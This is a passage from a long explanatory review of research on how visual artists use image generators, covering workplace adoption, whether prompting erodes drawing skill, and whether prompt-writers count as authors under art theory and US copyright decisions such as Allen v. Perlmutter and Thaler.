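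Artists who used to build their own image generators have less control over the picture when they direct one with prompts, which give access only to the output. In seven interviews artists described prompting as restrictive, while in three they recalled being fascinated by early text-guided models. One objection was that a finished model's associations between words and pictures are fixed, and that choosing them used to be the interesting part. In another seven interviews artists said that models hosted on company platforms were harder to alter. One artist said of a model on a personal machine, "I can misuse this model, I can hack this model".

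For *Ghosts*, Terence Broad retrained Stable Diffusion to suppress its ability to produce human bodies, which revealed the likenesses of well-known supermodels still stored in it. Each prompt was just the person's name. Broad made almost all the artistic decisions in the retraining, so it would be misleading to describe him as directing the model with words.

These artists mostly handed over programming. In eight interviews, they said chatbots were useful for reducing technical chores. One artist, who had once spent 95% of the time on technical problems, could now think more about content, the kind of shift Adobe promises. Two others missed the old way of working, when they had to learn the code.

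Their plans differed too. Artists in six interviews wanted to keep adding new AI tools, and artists in another six wanted to continue with the few they knew, including one who still runs old algorithms on a graphics card with three gigabytes of memory. Others wanted to slow down and concentrate on ideas, and two were thinking of leaving machine learning. Sanchez and colleagues did not observe whether the artists acted on these plans.

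### Adoption by choice and under pressure

Several of the Chinese painters did not feel they had the say over how their team worked that a creative director normally has. In 2022, P10's colleagues kept posting AI drafts in a group chat, and ignoring them made P10 feel "out of touch". By 2024, working in game art at a large company, P10 still disliked AI art but saw no choice, since everyone else on the team used it. P3 tried the tools for fear of being left behind. P6 recalled a client casually asking whether the team used AI for concept sketches while the team was still debating it.

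P14's four steps look much more like a free choice, since P14 had no clients and handed over the hardest task. P6's case is mixed, because P6 made the rule about faces but was working in a job where clients already expected AI. By 2025, four of the 14 painters said their communities had split into camps for and against AI, and P9 had muted several group chats to avoid both.

Elsewhere, peers and clients often discourage artists from using generative AI. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 verified professionals between October 2025 and January 2026, more than half of them in the United States. Of these, 88% never used image generators in their work and 99% disliked generative AI. One illustrator reported that publishing clients firmly forbid it, while advertising clients mind less. Another said that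 art directors "will blacklist immediately" anyone caught using it. Roughly a third of answers about clients and superiors described encouragement to use it, a third described discouragement, and a third described neither. The encouragement came mostly from formal employers, some of whom made using it feel compulsory.

Some artists who refuse to use image generators still have to work from generated pictures. A 3D artist in the survey reported receiving AI images from clients to use as a starting point. In this case the client comes up with the idea, with a generator's help, and the artist carries it out, which is nearly the reverse of what Adobe describes.

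The 88% is probably too high for artists in general. Jiang and colleagues recruited largely through artists' social networks, and they acknowledge that a survey presented as about workplace impacts may attract people with strong negative views. By contrast, Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), which draws on an April survey of 1,433 people in the United States and Britain, reports that 84.8% of American creative professionals felt positive about AI's effect on brainstorming. Adobe sells these tools, although the survey did not show its brand. The respondents included photographers, video makers and designers as well as illustrators. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, so averaging their results would not give a reliable figure.

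Some artists may also hide their use of AI. Game creators interviewed for *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026) worried that visible use of AI would make them look less competent. If illustrators feel the same, surveys will tend to undercount those who use it.

### Where "creative director" fits, and where it does not

The best support for Adobe's title comes from interviews with designers. For *Generative AI in the Applied Arts*, Andreou, Pereira and colleagues (2025) spoke to ten professionals for 20 to 30 minutes each and concluded that their work was moving from manual execution to conceptual thinking. The paper also describes artists as curators or orchestrators, terms partly taken from earlier scholarship. But Andreou and colleagues looked for people who already used the tools, and some of the workflows they quote show a smaller change than the conclusion describes.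 For example, one media artist sketches with Midjourney, an image generator, and then paints the picture.

Adobe's own research also found that people were spending more time on selection, direction and dealing with clients. This finding rests on interviews, because the survey was conducted only once and could not measure a change in how people spend their time. The survey found that, apart from brainstorming, people used generative AI mainly for finishing work. Among American photography professionals, 57.6% made substantial use of it to remove distracting background elements from photographs they had taken, and 45.1% to retouch colour and tone.

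Painters, by contrast, often do the retouching themselves. P14, for example, corrects generated colours. *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025), a review of interview and case studies, includes a study in which three Austrian experts found AI helpful for first ideas but could not use the results in production without extensive refinement. Much of that refinement is likely to be execution.

"Editor" suits an artist who mainly chooses among generated pictures and cuts out what does not belong. The artist may have to settle for less than they wanted. In *Exploring Normativity in Stable Diffusion*, Dutoit and Caramiaux (2026) asked 14 creative practitioners to make illustrations, and the generator added or left out details that nobody had mentioned. The participants said they felt disempowered and had to compromise. Unlike a creative director, who can send work back to a designer who understands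 the complaint, they could only try again with a tool that might repeat the problem.

"User of references" probably covers the largest share of the voluntary uses in these studies. It fits Georgia's redrawing, P6's saved colour schemes, the media artist's Midjourney sketches and the two Chinese painters who limited AI to early ideas. Illustrators worked from photographs and other people's pictures long before generators existed, so using generated images as references changes their role the least. They also still do most of the drawing, which affects whether they keep the skill.

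"Creative director" fits best for people who already had the authority it implies, such as the Marlin Company's art director, or P15 when talking to a client. One creative director in Adobe's interviews uses the software in a way the title doesn't suggest, to check whether the team's ideas are original. The team thinks up ideas for a client, gives the same brief to an AI system, and starts again if the system produces any of theirs, on the theory that such an idea cannot be original. The title fits worst for people like P10, or the 3D artist with a client's generated picture, who may spend the day choosing and correcting without having decided on either the idea or the method.

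## Whether directing preserves or erodes visual skill

An artist who uses a generator only for references still draws every day, while one who takes finished pictures from it may hardly draw at all. Critics expect such use to lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill, or of the demand for it, when a machine or another worker takes over the task. Trained artists may find that their skill doesn't help them direct a generator, or they may lose it because they stop practising. Beginners who start out with generators may never acquire it. Each of these possibilities needs separate evidence, since an artist's eye could be valuable in directing even if the next generation never develops one.

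### Whether trained artists direct better

The most direct test comes from Eisenmann and colleagues, who compared 50 professional artists with 49 laypeople at writing prompts. The artists had been active in visual art for an average of 22 years, and 47 of them had a master's degree or a doctorate, so the researchers recruited laypeople with the same levels of education. They also matched the groups on whether English was their first language.

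Each participant saw eight reference pictures, one at a time, and had two minutes to write a prompt of up to 30 words for each. In four trials, participants tried to copy the reference as closely as possible, and in the other four they tried to make a picture as different from it as possible, although the prompt had to start with set words, such as "A photo of a gray classic Mini Cooper". Stable Diffusion XL Turbo then generated four variants, and the participant had 30 seconds to pick one.

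Software scored the results. A model called CLIP turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and pictures with similar content or style get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats two lists as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the arrows. If each picture had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and two identical lists would give 1. A good copy has a high similarity to the reference, and a good divergent picture has a low one.

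| Task | Laypeople compared with artists | GPT-4o compared with artists |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (higher is better) | 0.03 lower | No significant difference |
| Divergence (lower is better) | 0.02 higher | 0.05 lower |
| Choosing among four variants | No difference (p = 0.71) | Not tested |

The artists did slightly better at both tasks. Being an artist accounted for about 3% of the variation in copying scores and 1% in divergence scores. Prior experience with AI made no reliable difference. Artists were somewhat more likely to name a style in their prompts, and prompts that named a style or set a scene tended to score better. So the artists' advantage seems to come from seeing what is in a picture and knowing the words to describe it.

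The artists may also have tried harder. They came from the researchers' own professional networks, and 22% waived the €3.75 fee. Nobody tested how well the participants could draw, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of years of drawing from the effects of an art education or a good eye that may have led someone to become an artist.

The result for choosing among variants is only weak evidence against the idea that taste is the skill that will last. The four variants were so alike that there was little to choose between (their average similarity was 0.93 in the copying task and 0.91 in the divergence task). The researchers also defined the best choice as the variant that CLIP placed closest to the reference in the copying task, or furthest from it in the divergence task. The experiment therefore tested how well people judge resemblance, not taste, which is more a matter of knowing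 which picture is better when there is nothing to match.

GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, wrote prompts under the same word limit. It matched the artists at copying and beat their average at divergence, although people still produced the best individual results in both tasks. Its divergent pictures also resembled one another more than an artist's did. Still, GPT-4o's performance should worry artists more than their narrow lead over laypeople, because their advantage was in describing pictures, and a general-purpose language model could already do that about as well.

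### Tests on newer models

The generator in that experiment was built for speed and is now old. No one appears to have repeated the comparison of artists and laypeople with a current generator. The closest study is *AtelierEval* (2026), which gave 360 prompt-writing tasks to 24 novices, 24 skilled users and eight language models, and ran the prompts on four image generators. Participants wrote each prompt once, without seeing the result.

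On one of the generators, skilled users scored 81.5 on tasks with explicit requirements, such as exact numbers of objects, positions or lettering, while novices scored 62.8 and the language models between 45.5 and 48.6. When the task was to imitate a picture, skilled users scored 70.4, novices 43.8, and the language models between 65.6 and 77.5. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o did well at describing a picture it could see. But people skilled with image generators aren't necessarily trained artists, and their lead over novices may come from practice at prompting.

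Skill at prompting may not stay valuable for long. *AtelierEval* found that the more advanced generators, which rewrite prompts internally, tended to even out the rated quality of different people's pictures. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested an aid that helps users express what they want. Without it, participants who used image generators at least weekly rated the match between picture and intention at 19.7 on average, against 17.6 for less frequent users, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With the aid, both groups averaged about 21.8. The comparison was exploratory and concerned experience with the software, not with art.

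Language models can also take over more of the wording than *AtelierEval* suggests. In the difficult test by Hu and colleagues, prompt rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model, more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score, while PromptEnhancer-32B, a specialised rewriter, brought almost no improvement. A general language model can therefore compete strongly with an artist whose main contribution is a well-worded prompt, at least when the request is already clear, though someone still has to know what to ask for.

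### Ideas and taste

Adobe expects artists to keep contributing taste after software takes over production. Most of the evidence people cite for this comes from the first wave of image generators. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Lee analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing platform. They identified about 5,800 users who had adopted AI, mainly from the labels on their posts, and compared changes in their work with changes in the work of non-adopters.

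The average adopter published about 7 extra works in the first month and 15 in the next. Output then fell but stayed above its original level. Zhou and Lee put the overall gain at 25%. By the sixth month, favourites per view had risen from about 2% to 3%, the 50% improvement cited in summaries of the paper. The subject matter of the average work became less novel, while that of the most novel works became slightly more so. Visual style became less novel in both the average work and the most novel works.

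Zhou and Lee conclude that having ideas and filtering the results are becoming the important skills. They have some evidence about ideas, since people who adopted AI tools and explored more novel subjects tended to earn more favourites. But they saw only the pictures people posted, not the ones they rejected, and they call their account of filtering speculative. Favourites measure how much other users liked pictures made with AI's help, so they cannot show whether anyone's own skill grew or shrank.

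A follow-up study, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), weakens the more optimistic reading. AI users contributed more novel works in total because they produced more works, but the average rate of novel works fell. The study found no benefit from combining people and AI beyond the extra volume.

Ideas matter to the result. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues (2026) showed abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people, who imagined pictures based on them and drew one for each shape. A version of Stable Diffusion XL, trained further on these drawings, generated pictures from the same shapes. The 255 raters, who did not know where the pictures came from, rated the artists' drawings the most creative. The non-artists' drawings came next and scored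 about the same as generated pictures whose prompts included a participant's idea. Pictures generated without such an idea scored lowest.

With a human idea added, the generator therefore matched untrained people but not artists. Part of the artists' lead may come from decisions they made while drawing. However, the generator worked from a single prompt and nobody corrected the results, so this test did not cover artists who direct a generator.

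Software may also come to compete on taste. *DesignTaste* (2026) gave image generators the briefs behind award-winning designs and scored the results against the originals. One model, ArtArk, scored higher than the winners on average, by about 1.4 points on a set of posters. On a second set, it scored higher on 148 briefs and lower on 141. The other generators all averaged below the winners.

The judge in that comparison was itself an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and results from Rondini and colleagues are a reason for caution. When they asked GPT-4o to rate their drawings, its scores agreed only weakly with people's (correlations between 0.13 and 0.44), and it rated generated pictures too highly. The correlations rose to between 0.57 and 0.68 after it saw examples rated by people. GPT-6.1 Sol may be a much better judge than GPT-4o, but artists can't learn much from a contest over taste until people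 judge it. For now, the claim that taste will outlast other skills is plausible but mostly untested.

### Whether skill fades without practice

The best-known theory of deskilling comes from Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). A craft worker both plans a job and carries it out, and Braverman argued that employers have a reason to split the two. If managers collect the workers' knowledge, plan the work and hand out instructions, they can hire lower-paid workers, who never learn how the whole job fits together.

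One of Braverman's examples was the programmed machine tool. Braverman thought machinists could have learned to write the programs, but employers usually gave that task to someone else. On this account, the technology makes it possible to separate programming the machine from running it, and the employer decides who does each. Later critics argued that Braverman underrated workers' resistance and the new skills that machines require.

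Image generators seem to reverse the pattern Braverman described, since the machine makes the picture and the artist plans it. His question about who does the planning still applies, though, because clients can take over some of it, as when they gave a 3D artist generated pictures as a starting point. His theory also concerns employers and their workers, so it explains little about a hobbyist who hands over colouring because it is dull.

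Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that freelancers face "compounding" deskilling. Clients generate a first version themselves, then pay a freelancer to check and correct it. Freelancers learn largely through paid work, and hours that used to build their craft now go into correcting a machine's errors. As the software improves, there is less to correct, so a freelancer who has spent years on corrections may be left without the old craft or a new one.

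This position paper draws on an unfinished interview study, and its two worked examples are translation and programming. Correcting pictures may differ from these in one respect, because repairing a badly drawn hand can take a lot of drawing, whereas approving a finished picture takes none. The effect on an artist's skill would then depend on which tasks the artist still does. The hobbyist P14, for example, hands over only the base colours and so still practises most of the craft.

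Measurements of fading skill come from fields other than art. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several. The most relevant to artists is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, because spotting a growth on a screen is a visual skill. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Other things may have changed over the same period, so AI may not explain the whole drop. The review also cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI help and showed no detectable loss of skill afterwards.

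These findings may not apply to drawing. The colonoscopy result concerns a visual judgement that AI had been helping doctors make. An artist who directs a generator still looks closely at pictures all day but may stop drawing by hand, so drawing skill might decline before visual judgement does. This is a guess, as no published study seems to have measured how well artists draw unaided before and after a period of using generators.

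### Whether beginners still acquire it

Beginners have more at stake because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. Saharan, Saharan and colleagues (2026) state the worry most fully in *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy*, a position paper with no data of its own. They argue that people develop judgement through "friction", the difficulty they meet while making something. A designer sketching a layout tries a composition, sees that it does not quite work and redraws it. Over many such attempts, the designer learns which marks work and where. A generator offers finished layouts, so the designer skips the small decisions that would have taught this.

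Saharan and colleagues have two invented characters debate the question. The Enthusiast says that prompts create friction too, because a wrong picture forces people to work out what they want. The Skeptic answers that this may mostly teach them how to manage the software, and adds that a prompt is in words, while someone who sketches is thinking in the medium of the finished work. The paper also quotes a warning from research on programming classes for artists that very fast tools may leave students with "directorial agency rather than learned craft".

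Some experimental evidence, though not from art, suggests that effort matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles, first with the option of asking an AI for help and then without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. Their performance depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked. If drawing works the same way, a student who tries a composition before generating one should lose less skill than a student who starts with the generator.

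Another concern is fixation, which means sticking to an early example without realising it. Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch as many ideas as possible for a chatbot's avatar in 20 minutes. Everyone saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. A third of them could use Midjourney V4, the current version in May 2023, another third could use Google's image search, and the rest had no aid. The researchers scored each sketch by how much it borrowed from the example:

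fixation score = features repeated from the example / 14

The statistical model's estimates imply that a typical sketch repeated about 3.3 of the example's 14 features with no aid, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. Generated pictures therefore increased fixation, but only slightly more than image search, which designers have used for years to find references. The Midjourney group also tended to produce fewer and less varied ideas than the group with no aid, although those estimates are uncertain. Some participants carried features of the example into their prompts, and others became fixed on the generated pictures instead.

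Something similar seems to happen in groups. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) examined 130,882 images from online events where people used AI to remix one another's pictures. As an event went on, the images became less novel and the remixes made smaller changes. Neither study followed anyone over time, so the two show how generated pictures can narrow ideas within a session, but not whether people become less inventive.

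### Studies of art students

The best data on assessed student work come from Shen, Lee and He's *Generative AI in creative education* (2026), a study of 133 students on character design and animation courses at a Chinese university. Of these, 74 said they had used AI in their final project. Two teachers graded the projects without seeing the students' answers about AI. AI users scored about 1.6 points lower out of 100 than similar students who had not used it, but the plausible range ran from 4.3 points lower to 0.9 higher, so there was no clear difference.

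The AI users believed they had learned more, rating the transfer of skills about half a point higher on a five-point scale. Across the whole sample, however, this rating barely correlated with the final grade (0.03). Students who said that more than a fifth of their work was AI-generated were more confident of its quality than those who had generated none, but teachers scored their work lower on visible signs of the students' own decisions. Students may therefore be poor judges of what they learn from using a generator.

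The students chose whether to use AI, and Shen and colleagues could adjust only for differences they had measured, such as earlier grades. A more basic problem is that students could use AI in their graded work, so those who drew less well could still get equal grades if the generator made up the difference.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward sustainable aesthetic education*, randomly assigned 63 art and design students to a two-week landscape sketching workshop with or without AI tools. Afterwards, the AI group scored about 3 points higher on a critical thinking questionnaire scored from 15 to 75, after adjustment for starting scores. But the students were rating their own habits of mind and knew which group they were in, and two of the researchers taught the workshop. The trial did not measure how well the students could sketch.

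Longer studies are rare. *Gen-AI-tecture* (2026) describes a two-year analysis of architecture courses by Choo, Park and Hong, in which Stable Diffusion went from a side tool for visualising designs to a central part of the creative process. They reported that students understood architectural workflows better, but that is not evidence of drawing skill. Outside art, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary school students, which estimated that those who took up AI got higher marks for homework but lower marks in closed-book exams. Art courses that grade only finished projects could miss a similar decline in what students can do unaided.

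Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning beginners to learn with or without a generator for at least a term, then having strangers grade drawings that everyone makes by hand. The test would need about 16 / 0.5² = 64 students per group, roughly twice as many as in the workshop trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Until someone does this, there is no direct evidence either that generators stop beginners from learning to draw or that they do no harm.

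### What directing may teach instead

Supporters of generators can reply that directing builds skills of its own, such as stating an intention, comparing alternatives and noticing what is wrong. Some students in the sketching workshop described this. One said the AI "kept asking me why I put certain things in the picture", so the student had to think of reasons. Another compared several versions and found that an early favourite was not always the best. Art directors have long earned a living from these abilities, so it would be wrong to treat them as lesser skills.

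Nobody has shown that people can learn visual skills equally well without drawing. Most of the artists in these studies had drawn for years before they directed anything, and the workshop students were sketching too, so the studies do not show what someone who has only ever directed would be able to see.

Teachers can combine image generation with drawing practice. In *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses* (2025), a study of primary schools, one teacher thought that children who draw poorly could practise basic skills by copying by hand a picture generated from their own ideas. Teachers also worried that children who relied only on generated material would skip the learning. *Artly* (2026) leaves all the drawing to the artist and uses AI to give feedback based on lessons that people wrote. Digital artists who tried it responded well, but later research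 will need to test whether it improves their drawing.

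## Whether the person who directs is the author

Directing a picture well does not automatically make someone its author, and "author" has two meanings. The artistic author deserves the credit or blame for how a work looks. The legal author is whoever copyright law treats as the work's creator, and usually has the first right to control copying. Critics tend to credit a Hollywood film to its director, but under American law the studio is normally the legal author, because the director works as an employee or signs a contract that makes the film a "work made for hire".

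### Art that other people executed

Buyers in Renaissance Italy knew that assistants did much of the painting in a master's workshop, and some bargained over it. In *Painting and Experience in Fifteenth Century Italy* (1972), the art historian Michael Baxandall quotes the 1499 contract for Luca Signorelli's frescoes in Orvieto Cathedral. Signorelli had to paint the faces and the upper half of every figure, mix the colours, and be present whenever anyone else painted. Five centuries later, the game artist P6 made a similar distinction and refused to use software on a character's face.

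A master's claim to authorship rested on more than the design, because assistants spent years learning to paint in the master's manner and the master could correct them as they worked. Signorelli's clients still cared who painted the faces, so they evidently did not think that design and supervision were enough.

From 1968, the American artist Sol LeWitt made wall drawings by writing instructions for drafters, and he often did none of the drawing himself. The instruction for *Wall Drawing 65* (1971) is to cover a wall with lines in four colours, neither short nor straight, that cross and touch at random. In *Paragraphs on Conceptual Art* (1967), he wrote that "the idea becomes a machine that makes the art". In a 1971 statement about the wall drawings, he accepted that each drafter would understand a plan differently, and called the artist and the drafter collaborators.

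Sol LeWitt's wall drawings, which other people drew from his instructions, are probably the closest precedent for prompting. But LeWitt treated the plan as central to the work and expected it to look different on different walls. For an artist who generates hundreds of pictures and rejects all but one, the picture is the work, and the prompt is only a way of getting it.

Film directors also execute little of what appears on screen. A cinematographer lights the scene, actors perform it, and an editor cuts the footage. In *Notes on the Auteur Theory in 1962*, the critic Andrew Sarris still treated the director as the author when a recognisable personality runs through the director's films. The philosopher Berys Gaut objected in *Film Authorship and Collaboration* (1997) that many films have several authors, because actors and others also make expressive choices.

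Masters and film directors can explain the reason for a decision, and the people they work with can apply that reason to details nobody has mentioned. A cinematographer who knows that a character is lying can light the whole scene accordingly. An image generator fills in such details from patterns in its training data.

Photographers are authors even though a camera understands nothing, so this lack of shared understanding cannot settle the question. But a camera leaves the composition to the photographer, while a generator fills in the kind of detail that an assistant would, without the shared purpose that allows a master to answer for an assistant's work. The gap may be narrowing, because where a language model plans the picture, a person can tell it that the character is lying and see what changes. Whether or not this counts as understanding, it gives the person some influence over details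 without having to list them.

### The philosophical arguments

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a book about action rather than art, contains perhaps the best argument for treating the person who directs as the author. Anscombe imagines someone who directs the construction of a building only by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports. She holds that this person knows what is being done as a maker does, not as a spectator would. If so, someone can be putting up a building without laying any of the bricks.

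However, Anscombe says that this director "must settle everything in a right order", whereas people who merely wonder how something might be done can leave many points open. Someone who writes a 30-word prompt settles very little. When OpenAI's model added a football trophy with a crown on it that the prompt never mentioned, the person who wrote the prompt had decided on neither the trophy nor the crown.

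Supporters can reply that hardly any artist controls every detail of a work. Watercolourists let paint run, and some artists present objects they did not make. In 1917, Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to a New York exhibition as *Fountain*, under the name R. Mutt. When the organisers refused to show it, an unsigned editorial in the magazine *The Blind Man* argued that it did not matter whether Mutt had made it by hand, because "He CHOSE it." On this view, selection can be a complete artistic act. But choosing the urinal made Duchamp the author of a gesture, and nobody credits him with the urinal's shape. Someone who picks one generated portrait from four may likewise be the author of the choice and the title, but not of the face.

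The case against calling the director the author starts from what happens during execution. In *The Principles of Art* (1938), R. G. Collingwood distinguishes craft, in which the maker plans the result beforehand, from art proper, in which artists find out what they are expressing by expressing it. He says good painters paint things because they do not know what the things are like until they have painted them. John Dewey argues in *Art as Experience* (1934) that artists think in the medium itself, choosing each stroke in response to how the last one looks. If Collingwood and Dewey are right, a person who hands over execution also hands over many of the decisions that make a work what it is.

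Collingwood partly supports both sides, since he also holds that a tune can exist complete in a composer's head before anyone plays it. By that reasoning, an artist who had imagined a picture in full would have a strong claim to it, whoever carried it out, but few people can imagine a picture that fully. Revising a prompt after studying the results is also a way of finding out what one wants, so the objection applies much more to someone who prompts once than to someone who works on a picture for a week.

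It seems most reasonable to judge artistic authorship feature by feature and to treat it as a matter of degree. A person authored a feature if they specified it, or if they noticed it, could have changed it, and kept it for a reason. By this standard, the blogger who asked for a raccoon scientist studying a chart authored the joke but not the mug with OpenAI's logo, unless the blogger noticed the mug and decided to keep it.

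### What US copyright officials count as control

Copyright protects expression, the particular form a person gives to a work, but not ideas. Officials and judges must therefore decide which parts of a picture a person controlled. In an 1884 case about Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde, the defendant argued that a machine had made the photograph. The Supreme Court upheld Sarony's copyright, citing the pose, the costume, the arrangement of light and the facial expression he had drawn out of Wilde.

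The fullest official treatment of image generators is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which followed a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of the result. It first considered cases in which one person directed another's work. American courts have repeatedly held that giving detailed directions for a commissioned work does not make the client a joint author. In one case, however, a man who had a printer rescale and combine a set of maps was the author, because the printer only transcribed what he had specified.

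On this reasoning, the Marlin Company's art director was not an author of Richmond's poster, despite supplying the joke, the desk and the visor. If the art director had sent the same email to an image generator, Richmond would not have been involved, but the art director would have contributed no more.

The U.S. Copyright Office showed how a picture can differ from its prompt by asking Google's Gemini for a cat wearing glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified fog, lighting, a centred composition and "highly detailed wood". The picture had the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the detailed wood. The software supplied the breed, colouring, pose and expression, and put a human hand on the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture.

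Revising the prompt does not strengthen a claim to authorship, in the Office's view, because each attempt "re-rolls" the dice, and effort is not a basis for copyright. The Office also rejected authorship by adoption, the theory that a person becomes the author of an unplanned result by accepting it. Law professor Daniel Gervais had compared this to walking into a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and finding one. Another commenter had compared repeated prompting to a painter dabbing at a canvas until it looks right, but a painter chooses where each dab goes.

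The second cat is weaker evidence of the user's lack of control than it seems, because a user who can fix the random seed would get the first cat again and still have no more say over its breed. Newer generators follow instructions better, often with the help of prompt rewriting. The Office regards this rewriting as a further loss of control because it changes the form of the person's words, so a generator that follows instructions better can leave its user with a weaker legal claim.

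Several critics think the Office's standard is too strict. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told it that a prompt should suffice if it is detailed enough for the picture to reflect a person's original conception. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* criticizes the Office for never clearly explaining why someone with enough influence over the result cannot count as directing it. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts the Office's refusal with its rule for photographs. If ten members of a photography club take nearly identical pictures of the Washington Monument one afternoon, the Office will register all ten.

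The comparison with photographs is probably the best of these criticisms. A photographer's choices may be slight, but they fix the angle and the moment, whereas a prompt for a low angle at dusk is only a request. That distinction was easy to defend when generators often failed to produce what was requested. As they become more reliable, it will depend more on the details the person did not specify.

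### What does qualify

Three decisions show what the Office will accept besides words.

| Work | What the person contributed | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic | The text, and the choice and layout of Midjourney pictures | Registered the text and arrangement, but not the pictures |
| *Rose Enigma* | A drawing of a masked face with roses, which the software made photorealistic | Registered the parts of the drawing still visible |
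| *Suryast* | A photograph, which software redid in the style of *The Starry Night* | Refused |

Kris Kashtanova made both the comic and *Rose Enigma*. The drawing behind *Rose Enigma* qualified for copyright protection because its outline, stems and leaves are still visible in the finished picture, while the photograph behind *Suryast* did not clearly show through. Controlling the layout visually therefore counts legally in a way that describing it in words does not. A very rough thumbnail might still fail if nothing recognisable from it survived.

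Editing an AI-generated picture can also count as authorship. The Copyright Office describes a Midjourney tool that lets a person select part of a picture and prompt again for that part only, for example to turn a trail through a meadow into a stream. Such tools can let a person control where individual elements go, and the Office decides case by case whether the changes are creative enough for copyright. Using AI-made backgrounds in a film does not affect the copyright in the film as a whole.

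Some AI art can therefore have copyright in the United States. By May 2025, the Copyright Office had registered more than a thousand works whose applicants disclosed and disclaimed AI material, according to the Library of Congress (2025). By January 2026, the Office put the number at "thousands". It receives about half a million applications of all kinds each year.

### Allen and Thaler

The main legal challenge to the rule on prompts concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which Jason Allen made with Midjourney and which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Allen (2024), in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, describes starting from a definite idea, women in Victorian dresses and space helmets performing opera in front of a large round window. Allen then wrote a prompt, studied the four results, and reworded it, 624 times in all. Allowing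 one minute for generating and an average of ten for reviewing, Allen estimates the time as:

624 × (1 + 10) = 6,864 minutes, or about 114 hours

Allen compares this to a film director who asks a cameraman for take after take, and notes that the record for one scene with dialogue is 148 takes. The comparison has some precedent. In 1999, a federal court in New York let a director who had never gone down in the submersible pursue a claim to authorship of footage of the *Titanic* wreck, because the director alleged detailed control over the lighting and camera angles. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen later compared Midjourney to a camera. Allen's lawyers also cited an article claiming that Sarony had left the staging and the camera to assistants, though the Supreme Court did not consider that.

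In *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office accepts that Allen worked hard, but argues that the 624 attempts show how little control Allen had. Midjourney warned in its instructions at the time that anything left out of a prompt would be "randomized", and that asking for a party with no cake would probably produce an image with a cake. A prompt for a green ceramic owl pitcher produced twelve pitchers with different shapes, shades and eyes.

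The number of attempts is weak evidence of how much control an artist had, because an artist with perfect control might need only one, and a person with none might stop at the first lucky result. It would be more useful to know what Allen changed between prompts and whether the picture changed to match. Allen refused to show the Office the prompts, saying this could be like explaining a magic trick. That was probably a mistake, since the prompts are the best evidence of what Allen specified.

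The Office overstates its case when it says that at each stage Allen could only accept a whole picture or reject it and try again. By its own account, Allen also used a Midjourney feature that makes four new pictures similar in style and composition to a chosen one. This gave Allen some influence over the next set, though much less than a mask or a sketch would have.

The dispute is over the part of the picture that Midjourney generated. Allen also edited the picture in Photoshop, and the Office says it would probably have registered Allen's own contributions if Allen had disclaimed the generated part. Allen declined and sought copyright in the whole picture. The Office adds that the case does not concern the newer models, released from early 2025, that can edit a picture step by step from instructions in plain English. So even if the Office wins, the position of artists who use those tools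 will remain unsettled. The Office argues that if it loses, the court can only send the application back to be reconsidered. Both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial, and no ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

News coverage sometimes confuses this case with *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in a picture and named a computer system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that an author must be human, noting that copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and that some rights pass to a widow or widower. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

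Thaler said the machine was the author, whereas Allen says he is the author and Midjourney was a tool. The appeals court did not decide whether using the machine could make Thaler the author, because he had not raised that argument in time. When the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, it does not endorse the lower court's ruling. *Thaler* therefore leaves open how much a human must contribute, which is the issue in Allen's case.

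### China, Japan and India

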